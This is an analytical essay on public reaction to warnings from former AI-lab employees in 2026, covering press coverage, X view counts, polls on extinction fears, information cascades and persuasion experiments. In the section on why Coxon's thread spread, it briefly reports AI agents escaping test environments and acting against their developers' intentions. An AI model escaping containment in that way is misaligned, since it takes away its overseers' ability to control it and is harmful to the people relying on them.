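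Zarkesh called the disclosure a "true olive branch", because labs guard these figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would publish theirs. Amodei gave it one sentence in his essay of 30 November, which Zarkesh found dismissive. Zarkesh conceded that OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits its competitive position, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to danger, since later training can make the same base model much more capable or much safer. But he wrote that any other measure would have faults too, and that a company that wants a reason to refuse an agreement will always find a respectable one.

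Anthropic's staff have grounds to distrust OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it neglected safety, and OpenAI's exit contracts gave later employees another reason. Zarkesh acknowledged this history and said that what he saw as OpenAI's carelessness had frightened him, but he now thought he had also been prejudiced against Altman. Anthropic may slow down while its rivals carry on if it trusts them too much, or reject an agreement that would have worked if it trusts them too little. Outside evaluators make both mistakes less likely, though Zarkesh expects some decisions will always depend on good faith.

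Zarkesh wanted Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other, and he urged Anthropic's employees to meet people from the rest of the industry, as he had. Fortune (2026) had reported in September that departing employees were asking colleagues whether they wanted to keep working on the technology, but Zarkesh did not ask anyone to quit. IThome's account includes no reply from Anthropic or the colleagues he addressed, whereas Hubinger had replied to Coxon within an hour and a half.

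### Corroboration, fatigue and the shift to the argument

The later warnings especially corroborate Coxon's claim that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Zarkesh, who worked at the company for almost two years and led a team, described the same belief and said he had shared it. He knew about Coxon's thread and had spent months talking to people in AI safety, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But he was reporting his own state of mind, on which he is the best witness, and he did so while praising the company.

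On other subjects, the former employees made different points. Robinson criticised a method of handling failure, Turner warned against giving AI systems authority, and Zarkesh wrote about rivalry and distrust. They can all be right, but their statements do little to confirm an estimate such as Hubinger's, and counting them as further predictions of extinction would misrepresent what they said. These accounts also come only from people who left or agreed to speak. Zarkesh remarked that few people leave Anthropic, and satisfied employees have less reason to publish letters.

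Some of the coverage suggests fatigue. Bloomberg described Robinson as joining a "growing chorus". thezvi's round-up for the first week of December gave Zarkesh's letter a single line among 33 headings, in a week that also brought a new OpenAI model, a government statement on cryptography and Amodei's essay. But reporters had been using the word "another" since at least January 2025, and the biggest audience came twenty months later. The Chinese site DoNews said in its headline that Zarkesh's letter had gone viral, but gave no view count to compare with Coxon's on X. There are no public counts for Robinson's or Hitzig's essays either. The decline in attention since September is probably real, because nothing since has produced a comparable reaction, but a crowded week, a different platform or a quieter tone could explain it as easily as boredom.

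Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that public attention to AI risk surged in September after Coxon's post, and that calls from chief executives for a slowdown added to it. By December such calls were no longer surprising, and a former employee could no longer make news merely by disclosing that the people in charge were afraid. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous development, and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

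That probably helps to explain why coverage of the later warnings dealt more with arguments. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) put Zarkesh's reasoning in the headline and left out his name. IThome's headline was his suggestion that Amodei and Altman sit down and talk. These reports contain nothing like the search through Coxon's scholarships and shares. This may be partly because Robinson and Zarkesh published long, specific and fairly generous texts, while Coxon wrote seven short posts. It may also be that critics don't investigate people whom few voters have heard of. The handful of reports available shows a shift towards arguments but is too small to establish the cause. Someone could test these explanations by collecting every article about each warning in its first two weeks and measuring how much of the text concerned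 the person.

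## What view counts, polls and experiments show about public response

Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter to Anthropic reached about 1 million in its first 48 hours, and Jacob Coxon's first post passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg compared these figures two days after Coxon resigned and asked why his warning had spread so much further than similar ones from more senior people. Coxon certainly had the largest audience of the three, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain. View counts also don't measure whether he changed anyone's mind.

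### What a view counts

The three figures cover different periods. Leike's post had been online for more than two years when Lichtenberg wrote, while Sharma's count covers only two days. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* gave Coxon's total as more than 115 million, and a few days later paddo gave 169 million, or 28 times Leike's total. The fairest comparison is between Sharma and Coxon after about two days each, when Sharma had about 1 million views and Coxon had more than 100 million.

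X also counts views separately for each post in a thread. Coxon's figure is for his opening post, but the 6.1 million may be for a later post in Leike's thread, the one with the "shiny products" remark that Lichtenberg quotes. If so, the comparison understates Leike's audience, because later posts usually get fewer views than the first.

One person can account for several views, although Lichtenberg at one point treats views as "over 100 million accounts". If the average viewer came across Coxon's post three times, for example, 169 million views would mean about 56 million people. View counts also depend on X's software, which tends to show a post to more people if it is already getting replies and reposts, so a post that does well in its first hour is more likely to do well in its second. Any change to that software between 2024 and 2026 would affect the comparison too.

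View counts do not measure agreement, since people who quoted Coxon to mock him added to his total. View counts also miss people reached elsewhere, such as the readers of Geoffrey Hinton's New York Times interview. These problems could easily distort a comparison by a factor of two or three, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of roughly 100 to one between two posts on the same platform in the same year.

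### Why Coxon's thread travelled further

Coxon had public support from colleagues still at the lab, which Sharma and Leike largely lacked. Evan Hubinger's reply came early enough to affect the thread's spread, since Stanciuc published an article about the reply at about 12:30 a.m. San Francisco time on the night of the thread. But Hubinger may have replied partly because the thread was already spreading. Hourly figures from X would show whether it spread faster after he replied.

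Coxon attributed the reaction to timing, because AI agents had recently escaped from test environments. The Free Press Journal similarly thought that the disclosure of a fourth Anthropic incident that week had amplified the effect. The incidents may have made people more willing to listen to Coxon, since readers in September had real examples of AI systems doing things their developers had not intended. However, more than 1,100 lab employees had signed an open letter in July, soon after the most famous escape, and Lichtenberg found that it drew no comparable political response.

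Lichtenberg gives most attention to a different change, the public turn against the data centres that train and run AI models. He reports that three opinion trackers, Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, all dated it to February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. In March, 65 per cent of 1,397 American adults polled by Quinnipiac opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). By September, Lichtenberg writes, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71 per cent against a local data centre, which made data centres less popular than nuclear power plants.

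The opposition also blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about 60 per cent of people in an Associated Press poll that September supported limits on new data centres. Neither Hinton in 2023 nor Leike in 2024 had such public anger to draw on.

But people who dislike data centres do not necessarily fear extinction. In the March poll, 72 per cent cited electricity costs and 64 per cent water use as reasons for their opposition. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that concerns about data centres and fear of extinction are "distinct channels of opposition" to the same technology. However, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other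 aspects of it. One worry may lead to another, or some people may simply distrust new technology.

The dates of other warnings are a better test. Sharma posted his letter just as opinion on data centres was turning, and David Robinson and Shaya Zarkesh published theirs after it had turned, yet none of them seems to have had an audience like Coxon's. The backlash may have helped Coxon, but it was not enough on its own to make a warning famous.

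Chance is hard to rule out as a reason why some things become popular. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested its role in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The rest were split into eight separate groups and could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the most popular songs more dominant, but which songs became most popular varied between groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere.

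If warnings spread in the same way, Coxon's thread had to be good enough to share, but a few early reposts could have decided whether it reached one million people or a hundred million. AI policy groups made several of those reposts within minutes. There is also a selection effect, because people try to explain the most popular of dozens of posts. Audience sizes on X vary so widely that the top post will be far ahead of the rest even in a year when nothing special happened. With only one case this large, nobody can say how much of its reach was due to luck.

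### Copying other people's judgement

A warning's popularity can make people believe it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called one form of this an availability cascade, and the murder allegation about Suchir Balaji seems to have spread this way. Such cascades happen because people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and repetition makes a danger easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein also noted that some people repeat a claim, or keep their doubts to themselves, to stay on good terms with others who believe it.

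As Lichtenberg points out, the claim that starts such a cascade may be true. So the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think him more or less credible than Sharma or Hinton.

An information cascade, by contrast, can occur even when everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose people decide one after another whether a technology is dangerous. Both answers are equally likely at first, and each person has a private hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time. Each person sees earlier people's answers but not their hunches. A hunch of "dangerous" multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a hunch of "safe" divides them by 1.5.

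The first person has a hunch of "dangerous" and gives that answer. The second has the same hunch and agrees. (If his hunch had been "safe", the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and we can assume that he would have trusted himself.) The third person can therefore work out that both of the others had hunches of "dangerous". Before she considers her own, the odds are

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a 69 per cent chance of danger.

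Now suppose her hunch is "safe". The odds fall to

2.25 / 1.5 = 1.5, or a 60 per cent chance of danger.

"Dangerous" is still more likely to be right, so the third person gives that answer even though her own evidence points the other way. She would have given it whatever her hunch, so the fourth person learns nothing from it. He is in the same position as she was, so he also copies, and so does everyone after him.

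When ten people have agreed, their answers still contain only two hunches' worth of information, so the chance of danger is still 69 per cent. Ten independent hunches pointing the same way would have raised it to 98 per cent, so someone who simply counts the answers will be far too confident. In this example, whenever the first two people agree, there is a 31 per cent chance that both are wrong and everybody else follows them.

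Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tried a similar game with student volunteers in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Each student in turn saw one ball privately, heard the earlier guesses, and guessed which of two urns the ball had come from. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible, so people do copy earlier guesses, but not every time the theory predicts.

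Public argument is more complicated than the game, because people share posts that are funny or infuriating, and most have never formed an independent view of AI that they could set aside. But the game still suggests a useful test for each endorsement of Coxon, whether the person knew something that earlier people did not. Hubinger knew from his own work how well alignment methods performed. A stranger who reposted the thread because thousands of others had done so added no information. Neither does a reader who dismisses a warning only because everyone else is laughing at it.

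Cascades of this kind are fragile because they depend on so little information. If the fourth person had evidence that was right 80 per cent of the time, it would carry odds of 4 to 1, enough to outweigh the 2.25 to 1 from the first two people. If her evidence pointed to "safe", she should answer "safe", which would give the people after her new information.

### How many people fear extinction

Pollsters can ask people what they believe, but the answers depend heavily on the question. YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were, "if at all", about the possibility of AI ending the human race, and repeated the question a year later in a survey summarised by MarketingProfs. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked whether extinction was likely. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*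 (2026) reported a survey about the size of the risk, which Public First conducted for Politico after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern, as YouGov had.

| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | Concern about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
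| YouGov, 27 November to 3 December 2024, via MarketingProfs | 1,110 US adults | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June 2026, via Jain | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September 2026, via The Blaze | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
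| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The last three rows mix questions about likelihood and concern, so they shouldn't be read as a rise from 27 to 73 per cent in four months. People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire. Quinnipiac's wording also set a low bar, since respondents only had to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" survival. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thought that asking how concerned people are probably biased the results of an earlier YouGov poll.

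Politico's figure has a similar problem. Its three groups add up to 63 per cent, whom Common Dreams described in its headline as people who "fear" that AI could end humanity. But 26 of the 63 points came from people who chose "moderate risk" and may not be afraid. Public First also polled more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. On average across the six countries, 12 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so Americans were gloomier than most.

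AI looks less alarming when people have to compare it with other dangers. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9 to 16 per cent included robots or AI, while 53 to 65 per cent included nuclear war.

Few people had made AI a political priority before Coxon's thread. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named it as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it. They may have thought extinction was too distant, or doubted that politicians could prevent it. Some may also have given a dramatic answer because the question was dramatic, without firmly believing it. That possibility is a good reason to give more weight to what people want done.

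The September polls broadly agree that many people wanted AI development slowed or paused. In Politico's American sample, 48 per cent favoured a pause in developing more advanced models and 31 per cent favoured carrying on. Support for a pause ranged from 45 to 51 per cent across the six countries surveyed. CBS News, which interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the United States had to compete with China. Coxon's idea of a temporary ban therefore had substantial support, at least in general terms, though many people wanted something milder.

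### Before and after 8 September

At least two pollsters asked the same question shortly before and after the thread, and neither found much change in opinion.

Quinnipiac asked people whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. In March 2026, 55 per cent said more harm, which Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported as an 11-point rise since the previous April. In September the figure was 53 per cent, which Quinnipiac called "little changed". Most of the shift in these polls therefore happened before Coxon resigned.

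In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was about as precise, the margin of error for the change is roughly 4 points, so the 3-point rise may be sampling error.

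Both questions are also about AI in general. Someone could become terrified of superintelligence after reading Coxon and still find chatbots useful in daily life. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is closer to what he wrote. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. A comparison over three years cannot isolate the effect of an event in one September, and YouGov had already found concern about extinction rising during 2025.

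Other pollsters recorded growing unease about AI before Coxon's thread. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll in which 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey in late June, also described concern as growing.

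YouGov reported sharper movement in September. It headlined its 18 to 21 September survey *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and in Britain, after that month's warnings, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Even a clear jump would be hard to attribute to Coxon, because Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared four days after the thread. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

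In a British survey by the polling firm Opinium, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Among people aged 18 to 34, about a third said so. People are unreliable judges of why they changed a habit, though, and some may have wanted to sound cautious. AI companies' usage records could confirm or refute the claim. A survey that followed the same people over time and asked which warnings they had seen would be better.

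### Trust in companies and scientists

Coxon accused companies that the public already distrusted. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Only 3 per cent trusted them a lot. Some 86 per cent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

This distrust can help a whistleblower by making people more willing to believe that companies are hiding something, but it can also hurt by making it more attractive to think that talk of doom is a marketing trick. A former employee who confirms that executives are frightened is asking a distrustful audience to believe that those executives are sincere.

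Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6 per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society. They did not find that AI was a polarised issue, but Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A warning that depends on scientific authority may therefore persuade one party more than the other, even if both have similar worries about AI.

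The September polls give mixed evidence on whether a partisan split was developing. In Politico's survey, 17 per cent of people on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In YouGov's, 53 per cent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about remedies. Among Donald Trump's 2024 voters, IrtaFax reports, 44 per cent supported a pause and 40 per cent opposed one, and nearly half thought the United States should avoid falling behind other countries even if that meant taking risks.

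### Experiments on the speaker

Experimenters can present the same message under different names to show whether people believe a warning because of who gives it, which polls cannot do. The best-known of these studies are old and had nothing to do with AI, so they suggest what may happen but do not measure how people responded to Coxon.

For *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave more than 200 Yale students articles on topics such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. Some students thought the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across all topics, a net 23 per cent of readers moved towards an article's conclusion when they thought its source was trustworthy, compared with about 7 per cent when they did not.

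Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Readers seemed to remember the claims but no longer connected them with the source. If this applies to AI warnings, an insider's credentials and attacks on the insider's character may both matter most in the first days. People might remember the idea that AI could kill everyone long after they have forgotten who Coxon was or whether he kept his shares.

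A speaker's apparent self-interest also affects how persuasive they are. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams compared a criminal and a prosecutor arguing about how much power the courts should have. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued against his own interest for stronger ones.

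This supports the idea that people are more inclined to believe a speaker who stands to lose something by speaking, and it would help explain why reporters so often mentioned the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. But everyone in the experiment could see where a criminal's interest lay, whereas people disagree about whether warnings about AI help or hurt a company's shareholders. A reader who thinks predictions of doom raise share prices will see a shareholder's warning as an advertisement, while one who expects regulation to lower them will see it as a sacrifice. An AI version of the study would need to ask participants which of these they believed.

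An insider also combines several qualities, including technical knowledge, access to the company and a willingness to give something up. To separate their effects, researchers could show people Coxon's text and attribute it to a current employee, a researcher who had resigned, an outside professor or a politician. They could also vary whether the speaker had kept any shares.

### Experiments on framing

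In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997), Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about the same planned Ku Klux Klan rally. One report stressed free speech and the other public order. Students who saw the free speech report were more willing to let the Klan speak, although the difference was less than one point on a seven-point scale.

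Journalists covering a whistleblower have a similar choice between emphasizing the public's right to know and the employer's right to keep secrets. The Klan study suggests that this choice would change some people's view of the whistleblower, but not by much, and perhaps less among people who already had firm opinions about AI companies. The study tested a single exposure in a laboratory, but real audiences see many reports with competing frames, which may partly cancel out.

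Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested more directly how people react to frightening headlines about AI. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater worry.

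Timnit Gebru and her supporters had feared that talk of superintelligence would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The experiments suggest that it does not make ordinary readers less concerned about those harms, at least in the short term. Readers can worry about both problems, but newspaper space, research money and legislators' time are more limited, and the experiments do not settle whether such talk diverts them.
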